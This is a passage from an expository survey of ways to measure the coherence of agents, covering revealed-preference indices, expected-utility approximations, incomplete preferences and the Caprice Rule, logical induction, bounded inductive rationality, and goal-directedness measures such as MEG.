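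The money pump index applies to a single cycle, so a researcher who wants one number for a person has to take the mean or median over all that person's cycles. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on the original paper, showed that computing the mean or the median is computationally hard. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* avoids this problem by averaging only over cycles of two purchases.

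A trader can profit from someone whose choices are coherent. Suppose she buys ten pears at $1 each and, after a pay rise, twelve pears at $2. A trader who bought twelve pears at the low price and sold them to her at the high one would make $12. If he also bought ten at the high price and sold them to her at the low one, he would lose $10 and be left with a profit of $2. She bought more only because she was richer, and her purchases satisfy GARP. The 2011 index leaves such cases out. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes a total money pump index that includes them. This index therefore tests a stricter condition, which is reasonable only if an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent on every occasion.

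All the budget indices depend on which budgets the agent faces. If someone spends $9 when pears cost $2 and plums $1, and $90 when the prices are reversed, she can't violate GARP whatever she buys, because any bundle worth $90 at the second prices would have cost at least $45 at the first. Her perfect score wouldn't be evidence that her preferences are coherent. Violations are possible when budgets cross, as in the earlier $9 example. Small violations may also come from recording errors. Echenique, Lee and Shum found that 396 of 494 households violated GARP in their food purchases, but the typical index was about 6%, which errors in the recorded prices could explain.

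### Closeness to expected utility

An agent that satisfies GARP has some utility function over bundles, but it may still fail to maximise expected utility. Suppose we replace the pears and plums in the $9 example with tickets on a fair coin. A heads ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if the coin lands heads. A tails ticket costs $1 and pays $10 if it lands tails. The agent has to spend $9, and it buys four heads tickets and one tails ticket.

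One purchase can't form a cycle, so Afriat's index is 1 even though the agent has made an obvious mistake. One heads ticket and four tails tickets would have given it the same even chance of $40 or $10 for only $6, leaving $3 for more tickets. Afriat's index can't measure this mistake because shrinking the budget changes how much the agent can buy but not the relative price of the tickets.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, therefore start from the relative price. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the probabilities of heads and tails, p₁ and p₂ the prices, and u′(x) the extra utility from slightly more money when the agent already holds x winning tickets. An agent that maximises expected utility and buys some of each ticket will stop where

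μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂,

because otherwise it could do better by moving a little money from one ticket to the other. Echenique, Imai and Saito assume that the agent is averse to risk, or at least neutral, so u′ never rises as x grows. For our agent, the right-hand side is 2. Since u′(4) can't exceed u′(1), the equation holds only if μ₁/μ₂ is at least 2. The agent must have acted as though heads were at least twice as likely as tails, when in fact they are equally likely.

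The measure is the smallest number e for which a single utility function fits all the agent's purchases, if the agent's odds between any two outcomes may differ from the true odds by a factor of up to 1 + e in each purchase. Fitting our agent's purchases takes a factor of at least 2, so e is at least 1. A factor of 2 is also enough, so e is exactly 1. If the agent gave heads a probability of 2/3 and cared only about the average payout, a dollar spent on either ticket would be worth the same to it, so four heads tickets and one tails ticket would be as good as anything else it could buy.

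We can change the prices instead of the beliefs. The agent's choice would have been correct if it had misread the prices and thought that the two tickets cost the same. Or we can leave both unchanged and multiply the agent's utility by a different factor for each outcome. Echenique, Imai and Saito prove that all three methods give the same e, so we can use e without assuming which of them describes the agent's mistake.

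Suppose the agent later buys one heads ticket and four tails tickets when heads tickets cost $1 and tails tickets $2. We can explain this purchase only if the agent now thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. Afriat's index falls from 1 to 2/3, as it did in the fruit example, but e stays at 1 because it depends only on the largest distortion that any purchase needs. This makes e sensitive to a single extreme choice, and e also depends on the prices. In one experiment with 1,119 people facing the same 25 budgets, 172 had exactly the same e of 3.5925. A single budget determined that figure, with prices of 1 and 0.2177, a ratio of 4.5925 to 1.

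In that experiment and two others, people whose Afriat index was close to 1 still differed widely in e. Some of the difference could reflect the extra assumption about risk rather than incoherence. Someone who enjoys risky bets may pay more for them than their average return and still maximise expected utility, yet no utility function that Echenique, Imai and Saito allow will fit those choices exactly. They defend the assumption by pointing out that someone who enjoys risk would put everything on one outcome, and that few people in these experiments often did so. They also have a version for cases where the researcher doesn't know the agent's probabilities. Under that version, our first purchase would not be evidence of incoherence, because the agent might believe that heads is twice as likely as tails.

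### Whether gaps in preferences should count

These measures have no good way to treat incomplete preferences. For example, an agent may prefer a Fabergé egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and a wedding album with a dollar to the album alone, but be unable to decide between the egg and the album, whether or not either comes with a dollar.

Suppose an agent is offered two versions each of two objects, and it prefers one version of each object to the other but has no preference between different objects. If we make it choose and it flips a coin wherever it has no preference, each of the four possible triples has one settled choice and two random ones. The triple is cyclic only if both coins land a particular way, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, the agent has the same coefficient of consistency as one that has no preferences at all. Allowing it to answer "neither" makes its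 score worse if we record those answers as ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends Kendall and Babington Smith's count of inconsistent triples to ties, which raises the maximum for four options from two to four. Our agent reaches this maximum because in every triple it ties one object with both versions of the other, but doesn't tie those two versions with each other.

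The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who writes as EJT, argues that such an agent need not lose anything. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he suggested a policy of never taking anything worse than an option already turned down. This protects the agent from being led to a worse result, but the agent can still miss an improvement. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents?*, he proposes a broader rule, the Caprice Rule, which describes the agent by several utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Before it trades, it lists the available sequences of trades and rejects any whose result is worse, in this sense, than that of another. It may then choose freely among the rest.

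Suppose one function assigns 10 to the egg and 5 to the album, the other assigns 5 to the egg and 10 to the album, and a dollar adds 1 to both. The agent has the egg. A trader will offer the album for the egg and, if the agent accepts, will then offer the egg and a dollar for the album. The agent can end up with the egg (10 and 5), the album (5 and 10), or the egg and a dollar (11 and 6). The last is better than the egg on both functions, so under the rule the agent must make the first trade, after which it may keep the album or trade again. An agent that traded only for things it strictly preferred would refuse the album and never be offered the dollar.

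The rule also protects the agent from the earlier money pump, in which it trades the egg and a dollar for the album and then trades the album for the egg alone. The agent loses nothing because of the gap in either case, although the triple count would give it the same score as an agent that chooses by flipping a coin.

Johan Gustafsson, whose money pumps for the four axioms came up earlier, rejects this kind of defence. Thornley explains that Gustafsson's argument against incomplete preferences relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. Under that principle, an agent holding the album could rationally swap it for the egg, even if it once had the album and a dollar. Thornley answers that we can't infer how capable agents will behave from a principle about rational choice, and that they may well take account of what they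 have given up.

The Caprice Rule needs foresight, because an agent that doesn't know it will be offered the egg and a dollar may keep the egg and miss the extra dollar. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that agents with gaps in their preferences can therefore gain by filling them in advance. In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, and David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

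John and David could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is that they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to complete them. They also list weaknesses in the argument. For example, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the two men have to agree about which offers are likely.

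Thornley replies that an agent that can see the offers coming gets the same benefit from the Caprice Rule without a contract. If it can't see them, the benefit depends on how likely each offer is. Suppose the agent has to choose between the egg and the album now. With probability 0.5, someone will later offer the egg and a dollar for the album, so taking the egg is a mistake. Otherwise, someone will offer the album and a dollar for the egg, so taking the album is a mistake. An agent that takes the egg with probability p makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p, so a fixed preference wouldn't help. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, always taking the album would reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.4. Even then, it is unclear whether the agent would be better off by its own standards, because it would also have given up any chance of the egg for a greater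 chance of the album.

A more serious objection to exempting gaps is that the agent avoids losses only by behaving as though it had none. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, one commenter suggests that the Caprice Rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, because each decision about a gap settles how it will act later. Suppose our agent turns down the egg and a dollar to keep the album. Under Thornley's earlier policy, it will never trade the album for the egg alone. Someone who sees only the second refusal will think that it prefers the album to the egg. Thornley accepts part of this, but says that the agent would have to face a wide enough range of choices before its preferences were complete, which might take a very long time or never happen.

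*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal defence of Thornley's position, distinguishes what an agent does from what it would have been willing to do. A mule that can't compare hay with water still has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to go to the water. The post proves that an agent can avoid all foreseeable losses by following a rule much like Thornley's, even when it is uncertain about future events. If the agent never comes across options it hadn't thought of, its past choices don't fill any gaps in its preferences. If it does, only a limited number of gaps can ever close, and some always remain. A commenter objected that the mule argument only moves the problem to the start, so that the completion of the agent's preferences "happens immediately at timestep zero", when it picks its plan.

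Measured coherence depends heavily on whether we test the agent's choices separately or let it plan them together. The cyclic triples of the egg and album appear when we ask about each pair separately and the agent treats the questions as unrelated. If it faced the same options as a series of real trades that it could foresee, it would follow its rule and a trader could make no money from it. An agent can therefore have a high count of cycles and a guaranteed loss of zero.

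Measuring gaps separately from cycles would be more informative. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, including separate measures for its beliefs and its tastes. For example, under the two utility functions above, the agent prefers the egg only once we add $5 to it, and prefers the album only once we add $5 to the album, so the gap is $10 wide. If the agent were indifferent between the two, adding a cent to either one would decide the choice.

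## Coherence relative to a limited opponent

An inconsistency costs an agent money only if somebody can find it. A full account of guaranteed loss assumes an opponent who finds every inconsistency, however much calculation that takes. If we limit the opponent's ability to find inconsistencies, an agent can be incoherent by the classical standard and still avoid guaranteed loss against any opponent it is likely to meet.

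A third commenter in the 2024 LessWrong exchange suggested calling a system inexploitable with respect to you, and therefore at least as coherent as you are, if you cannot see how to construct a Dutch book against it or how to drain its resources through any other series of dealings.

The person who gives each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of 0.1 has a guaranteed loss of 0.90 under the total cap against an opponent who has computed the digit. An opponent who cannot compute it has no sure way to profit from her. If he buys a dollar ticket on every value, he pays a dollar and collects a dollar, and if he buys tickets on only some values, he is gambling. An opponent who has proved only that the digit is odd can make a smaller sure profit. Under the same cap, he can buy a 20-cent ticket on each of the five odd values for a total of ten cents and collect 20 cents, so she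 loses 0.10. If her probabilities had added up to 1.1, even an opponent who knew nothing about the digit could have made a sure profit by selling her a ticket on every value.

The commenter's last step, from "you can't exploit it" to "it is at least as coherent as you", doesn't follow. If the dogmatist who is certain of rain knows nothing about betting, he won't see how to exploit the forecaster with 0.6 and 0.5, yet she is less coherent than he is. Finding inconsistencies in someone else's probabilities is a different skill from keeping your own consistent. Two mathematicians may also be able to exploit each other, because each knows a theorem that the other doesn't.

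### Yudkowsky's argument about advanced agents

Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, applies a similar idea to agents more capable than people. It starts from losses that people can easily see, including one based on the Allais paradox.

Suppose someone's prize depends on two ten-sided dice, which together give a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, he wins $1 million on a roll of 90 or more. If it is set to B, he wins $5 million on a roll of 91 or more. Like most people, he prefers B, so he pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. The first die then shows a 9. A would now give him $1 million for certain, while B would give him a 90% chance of $5 million. He prefers the certain million, as most people do, so he pays another cent to move the switch back. The switch is now where it started,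 and he has spent two cents. If the first die had shown anything else, he would have won nothing at either setting and wasted one cent.

Yudkowsky argues that strong and general optimisation will tend to remove such behaviour, because it causes a clear loss that a little computation could prevent. This optimisation might come from natural selection, training, or the agent's own efforts to improve itself.

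He doesn't expect the result to be full coherence, which would take too much computing. Suppose A is a theorem that an agent hasn't yet proved, and B is a lemma that makes the proof much easier. The agent might give A a probability of 0.3 when asked about it alone. If the same person then asks about "A and B", the agent might say 0.5, because the mention of B makes A look more likely. Its later number for "A and B" is higher than its earlier number for A, though the agent need not have held two clashing probabilities at the same moment.

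Anyone who could predict this change could profit from it. He would buy a ticket on A for 30 cents, mention B, and then sell the agent a ticket on "A and B" for 50 cents. He would be sure to make at least 20 cents, because the ticket he bought pays out whenever the one he sold does. Someone who noticed the change only afterwards would have missed the chance to buy the 30-cent ticket.

Arbital therefore offers two weaker claims. The first is that advanced agents will obey some bounded version of the probability laws, and that humans will find no departures from it. Yudkowsky thinks this is plausible but acknowledges a large gap, since the claim doesn't specify what the bounded version would be. He prefers to base practical conclusions on the second claim, that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large violation. If people can foresee a serious mistake with their limited resources,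 a more capable agent can also foresee it and avoid it.

He allows for exceptions. An agent might keep a predictable inconsistency that never causes it a loss. A system might also become powerful because its builders ran a fixed algorithm on a huge amount of hardware, without any process that removed its inconsistencies. And there might be an undiscovered standard that is better than probability theory and expected utility.

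Yudkowsky's argument also requires that we should reason about an agent as though it were coherent once we can no longer foresee its violations. He knew of no relevant case in which this would fail. Thornley's agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is arguably one, since it avoids every foreseeable loss without having a single utility function. An observer who assumed it had such a function might wrongly expect an extra dollar to settle its choice between the egg and the album.

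### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a precise standard for beliefs, which requires only that no opponent with limited computing time can exploit the reasoner. De Finetti's standard rules out every Dutch book, including those that depend on a digit of pi that nobody can compute.

Their reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day. Each sentence has a share worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability is the price at which it must buy or sell that share. A separate process publishes theorems as it proves them. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

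The opponents are programs called traders. On day n, a trader outputs a strategy for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to output the strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying a hundred shares to selling a hundred when a price reaches 50 cents.

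A labelling of sentences as true or false is possible on day n if it follows the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. For each possible labelling W, let V_n(W) be the trader's total gain or loss up to day n, with its holdings valued as if W were correct. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over every day and every labelling possible on that day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

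For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than the $4.50 it has spent by day 9. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth a dollar. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing, so it exploits the reasoner.

The trader can gain before its bets are settled. Suppose the axioms prove "X or Y" but prove neither X nor Y alone. A trader buys ten shares of X at 20 cents each and ten of Y at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once "X or Y" has been published, the shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling, so the trader has gained at least $5.

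### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their reasoner so that a computer can run it and no efficient trader can exploit it. They show that these two requirements imply formal versions of ten others, many of them from earlier work on uncertainty about logic. The proofs mostly describe a trader that would get rich if the reasoner lacked the property being proved.

The price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, a trader could buy a share at the lower price, sell it at the higher one, and gain more than ten cents each time. The final prices must also be coherent. If the price of some theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof appeared and gain ten cents on each. Similar trades rule out final prices that break the addition law.

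A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute cannot end up with a price of 0 or 1. Suppose its price fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar, but its number of shares would grow without limit, and the published theorems would never rule out that the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation even though the trader might end up with nothing, because only its possible gains have to grow without limit. In this respect the criterion is stricter than a ban on Dutch books.

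These results concern the distant future, and simpler programs also approach coherence in the limit. Unlike them, a logical inductor can recognise patterns long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each input n, the only way to prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is to run the program, which might take far more than n days. An efficient trader can still write down that claim on day n. If the reasoner kept pricing these claims below 95 cents, the trader could buy one, wait for its proof, make at least five cents, and start again. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach a dollar.

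The same reasoning extends inductive coherence from triples of sentences to more complicated relations. For example, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, then for large enough n, the reasoner's probabilities for the nth group must add up to nearly 3 by day n, even if it does not know which three are true.

Remote digits of pi have no such pattern, as far as anyone knows. Suppose the nth claim is that a particular digit, too remote for anyone to compute until long after day n, is a 7. If efficient traders cannot predict these digits, the price of the nth claim on day n must approach ten cents. If prices kept returning to eight cents, a trader could buy each time and gain an average of two cents a share, because about one share in ten would pay a dollar. It could limit its losses by waiting for old shares to be settled before buying many more. So this standard eventually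 requires the ten equal probabilities in the earlier example, even though they violate the classical standard.

A logical inductor also has a form of updating coherence. Its present probability for the nth sentence approaches the probability it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day. It can assign probabilities even to sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The price of that sentence settles close to 50 cents because traders cannot respond abruptly at exactly that price. If they could, they would buy below it and sell at or above it, and no price would be stable.

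### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices by combining all the traders into one and setting prices that this combined trader cannot beat. Each day, their algorithm does the following.

- It extends a list of all the efficiently computable traders. To build the list, it pairs every possible program with every possible time limit and cuts off any program that overruns.
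- It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
- It adds up the copies' orders, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the copies can never lose more than $2 between them. If any trader exploits the reasoner, the combined trader therefore does so too.
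- It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true.

The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between zero and one dollar. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm tries sets of fractional prices until it finds one close enough to such a set.

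The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the reasoner.

### From beliefs to choices

Logical induction covers only beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related standard for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Programs called hypotheses take the place of the traders. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a specific reward.

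The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis's recommendations and they have earned less than predicted. The total reward from these tests, minus the total the hypothesis predicted for them, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

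Suppose the agent can choose in each round between a known reward x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known reward and promises exactly x. The reward always matches the promise, so after some point the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for promises closer to 0.5, such as 0.499. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn on average at least x or 0.5, whichever is larger in each round. It must therefore almost always take x when x is above 0.5 and the bet when x is below 0.5. The agent learns to value the bet at 0.5 without calculating the digits,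 guidance that Savage's theory could not provide.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but cannot bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that one with a bad record can eventually bid again.

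They prove that if some easily identified option always guarantees a reward of at least L, the agent will earn at least L on average in the long run. They interpret this as protection against schemes to extract money from the agent. The protection holds even against someone who can predict the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program is going to choose the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice and both rewards would always want the other option, much like the machine wired to defeat its own predictions. The bounded agent learns from experience that it gets nothing when it takes the second option, so it almost always takes the first.

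This theory shows how strong an opponent an agent can withstand. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent computable within some time limit cannot meet their standard for every hypothesis computable within that limit. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's next choice, recommend a different one, and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never show that the prediction was false. But the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. Multiplying the limit by a factor that grows with the number of rounds, however slowly, is enough.

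The theory doesn't establish that such an agent is coherent. Its rewards are numbers from the start, so the theory doesn't address circular preferences like those of the fruit-swapping agent. The agent also pursues only the current round's reward and ignores effects on later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified standard would imply coherence properties like those of logical induction.

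### Whether this gives a measure

The logical induction criterion doesn't assign a degree of coherence to an agent's current probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an agent's probabilities on any finite number of days never affects whether it meets the criterion, so no finite record of those probabilities can show whether it does. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if its probabilities were all changed to zero for the first billion days.

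We also can't work out in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price would always be within that margin of a dollar. We could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a margin and a later day on which the price was too low. One of these searches would always succeed, because the final price of an unprovable sentence is below a dollar. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do.

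The algorithm's limit on what each trader can win is far too high to be useful. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2 between them, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars.

The standard does allow some comparisons, because we can change the class of traders. A shorter presentation of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), notes that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A reasoner that is safe from every trader whose running time grows no faster than n³ is also safe from those limited to n². We could call it more coherent than one that is safe only from the n² traders. But many classes of traders don't contain one another. If one reasoner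 is safe from traders good at factoring large numbers but not from those good at computing digits of pi, and the reverse is true of another reasoner, their ranking depends on which traders we choose.

A numerical scale would have to state how much computing power an opponent needs to exploit a given agent. Neither Garrabrant and colleagues nor Oesterheld and colleagues provide such a scale. Their results concern how running times grow, not how many steps a particular opponent needs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions in AI safety, identifies a closely related gap in the theory of logical inductors, which gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks.

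To fill the gap, we would have to choose the opponent's program before seeing the agent's probabilities, then count the steps it took to find a sure profit of a given size under a given cap on the stakes. If we instead counted the steps in the shortest calculation that yields a Dutch book, almost any incoherent agent would be easy to exploit. For the person betting on a remote digit of pi, a very short program could print "buy the ticket on 7", or whichever digit is correct, but the hard part is knowing which program to run. With the program chosen in advance, one that starts by adding up the probabilities of opposite events would exploit the forecaster with 0.6 and 0.5 almost at once, but would need a very long time to exploit the person betting on pi. A program that came with a large table of pi's digits might exploit both in a few steps.

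## Measuring coherence from behaviour as a whole

A betting test needs an agent that will name its prices, and a preference test needs one that will choose between listed options. For an ant, a company or a robot, we may have only a record of what it did. We could fit a utility function to that record, as researchers do with stated choices, but one will always fit if we don't restrict what the function can be about.

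### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact to argue that coherence theorems don't tell us how an advanced AI would behave. In Grace's reconstruction of his argument, a creature lies twitching on the ground. We can invent a utility function that equals 1 if the creature does exactly what it actually does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. A "situation" here includes the whole history of the world so far. The creature then maximises expected utility. We could invent such a function for any other sequence of movements.

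The objection also weakens the evidence from money pumps. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Likewise, the agent that swaps fruit in the money pump might have wanted to hold each fruit for a while. The axioms don't require it to care only about the fruit it ends up with.

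Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Few agents that start out wanting ordinary things like money will end up wanting one exact series of twitches. She also replies that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on ones an observer invents. Suppose a digital assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off on the condition that its owner goes only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something that looks worse than the $5 membership. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes accepting offers. But if it really wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is incoherent and has a reason to change.

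This second reply is plausible, but it doesn't help someone who can see only the behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars, one holding a contented couple and the other a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car moves, so an observer would have to wait or look inside to tell them apart. The reply about probability is easier to turn into a measure. We can ask how likely the behaviour would be if the agent had a goal, and how likely it would be otherwise, instead of asking whether some goal fits the behaviour.

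### Drawing goals at random

A proposal developed in 2024, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo as mentor, makes this comparison directly. It led to a workshop paper by Xu and Rivera, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which examines whether a policy is close to the best one for many reward functions. A reward function gives the agent points for each state it reaches or step it takes.

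We can produce a policy at random in two ways. We can pick an action at random for every state, or we can draw a random reward function and then pick a policy that earns as much as possible under it. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio

C(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

A score above 1 means that the policy is more typical of an agent pursuing some reward than of one acting at random.

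Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen and a study, and at each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other room. It has four possible policies: settle in the kitchen, settle in the study, always stay put, or always move. If we choose its actions at random, each policy has a probability of 1/4. If we instead draw a random reward for each room, which the robot collects at every step it spends there, the best policy is to settle in the room with the higher reward. Each of the two settling policies then has a probability of 1/2 and scores 2 (1/2 divided by 1/4), while the other two policies score 0. A robot that preferred variety would have a good reason to keep moving, but a reward that depends only on which room the robot is in can't represent that preference.

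The scores change if we attach rewards to steps instead of rooms, so that staying in the kitchen, staying in the study and moving in each direction each have their own random reward. If the robot cares about the distant future as much as the present, it should keep moving whenever the average reward for the two moves is higher than the reward for staying in either room. If the rewards are drawn uniformly, the probability of this is 7/24. Always moving then scores 4 × 7/24, or about 1.17, while each settling policy scores about 1.42. Always staying put still scores 0, because a patient robot would make one move to reach the better room. The score therefore depends on which rewards we think an agent might have and how likely we think each one is.

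The original proposal favours simple goals by making most draws sparse, with rewards on only some steps. The ratio is still hard to calculate directly. Ten states with four actions each, for example, allow more than a million policies, and hardly any random reward function will make a particular one the best. The researchers therefore produced half their policies from random rewards and half from random actions, and trained a classifier to predict which method had produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability of p that a policy came from random rewards, the policy's coherence is p/(1 − p). For a robot that settles in the kitchen in the first version of our example, p is 2/3, so its coherence is again 2.

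In small artificial environments with ten states, policies that stayed put in many states had more often come from random actions, while policies that passed through states with many exits had more often come from rewards. How often a policy stayed put was the best clue to its origin. A simple logistic regression did about as well as a small neural network. But the method depended on the structure of the environment. When the researchers made the effects of actions completely random, the best policies for different rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so there was little for a classifier to detect.

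They also tried a standard test problem in which a simulated taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. They trained 50 policies on rewards found only in final states and 50 on rewards spread over every step, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers' ratings of other policies matched the researchers' expectations. For example, the classifiers rated policies trained on the real task as more coherent than copies in which the researchers had altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

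However, when the researchers rated taxis at different stages of training, the score rose for roughly the first 10,000 practice runs and then fell. The score probably fell because the taxis had far more practice than the policies the classifier had learned from, which had only 1,000 runs each. It is unlikely that the taxis were becoming less goal-directed. A classifier can also pick up quirks of the training method, since the researchers used trained policies in place of truly optimal ones.

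### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), captures how much this helps by comparing predictions based on a goal with predictions that treat every option as equally likely.

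A goal alone doesn't determine what an agent will do, because the agent may be more or less competent. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, such a policy chooses option d with a probability proportional to e^(βU(d)), where U(d) is the expected utility of d and β represents competence. When β is zero, the policy is completely random, and as β grows, the policy approaches the best possible one.

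The score is the accuracy of the best prediction in this family, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[Σ_D (log π′(D) − log(1/n_D))].

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π′ is one of the predictions, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. The term π′(D) is the probability that π′ assigned to the option the agent took, given what the agent could observe.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a β of about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. A coin-flip prediction gets log 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A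 mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always walked away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since we could predict it perfectly by assuming that it was trying to avoid the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such agents negative scores if we preferred.

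Suppose another mouse always goes left. We can predict it perfectly, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so its score for cheese is 0. Its score for a goal about which way it walks is 0.69. The twitching creature would do equally well on a test that allowed goals about its own twitches. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by choosing variables, such as where the cheese ends up, that leave out the agent's own actions. If we don't know the agent's goal, we can search over all utility functions of those variables and keep the highest score. For the same reason, they doubt that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be very informative.

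One test of MEG used a small grid world in which an agent must reach a corner without stepping onto a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. The first drop seems too large for such a small loss of reliability. This is probably because MEG predicts that harmful mistakes will be rarer than harmless ones, whereas these agents, when acting at random, were as likely to step towards the cliff as in any other direction.

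When the researchers searched for the best-fitting goal instead of using the true one, the agent with one random action in ten scored 26.1. The search worked less well for the best policy, where it found a goal that scored 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the true goal. This can happen because the search is not guaranteed to find the best fit, so its result is only a lower bound.

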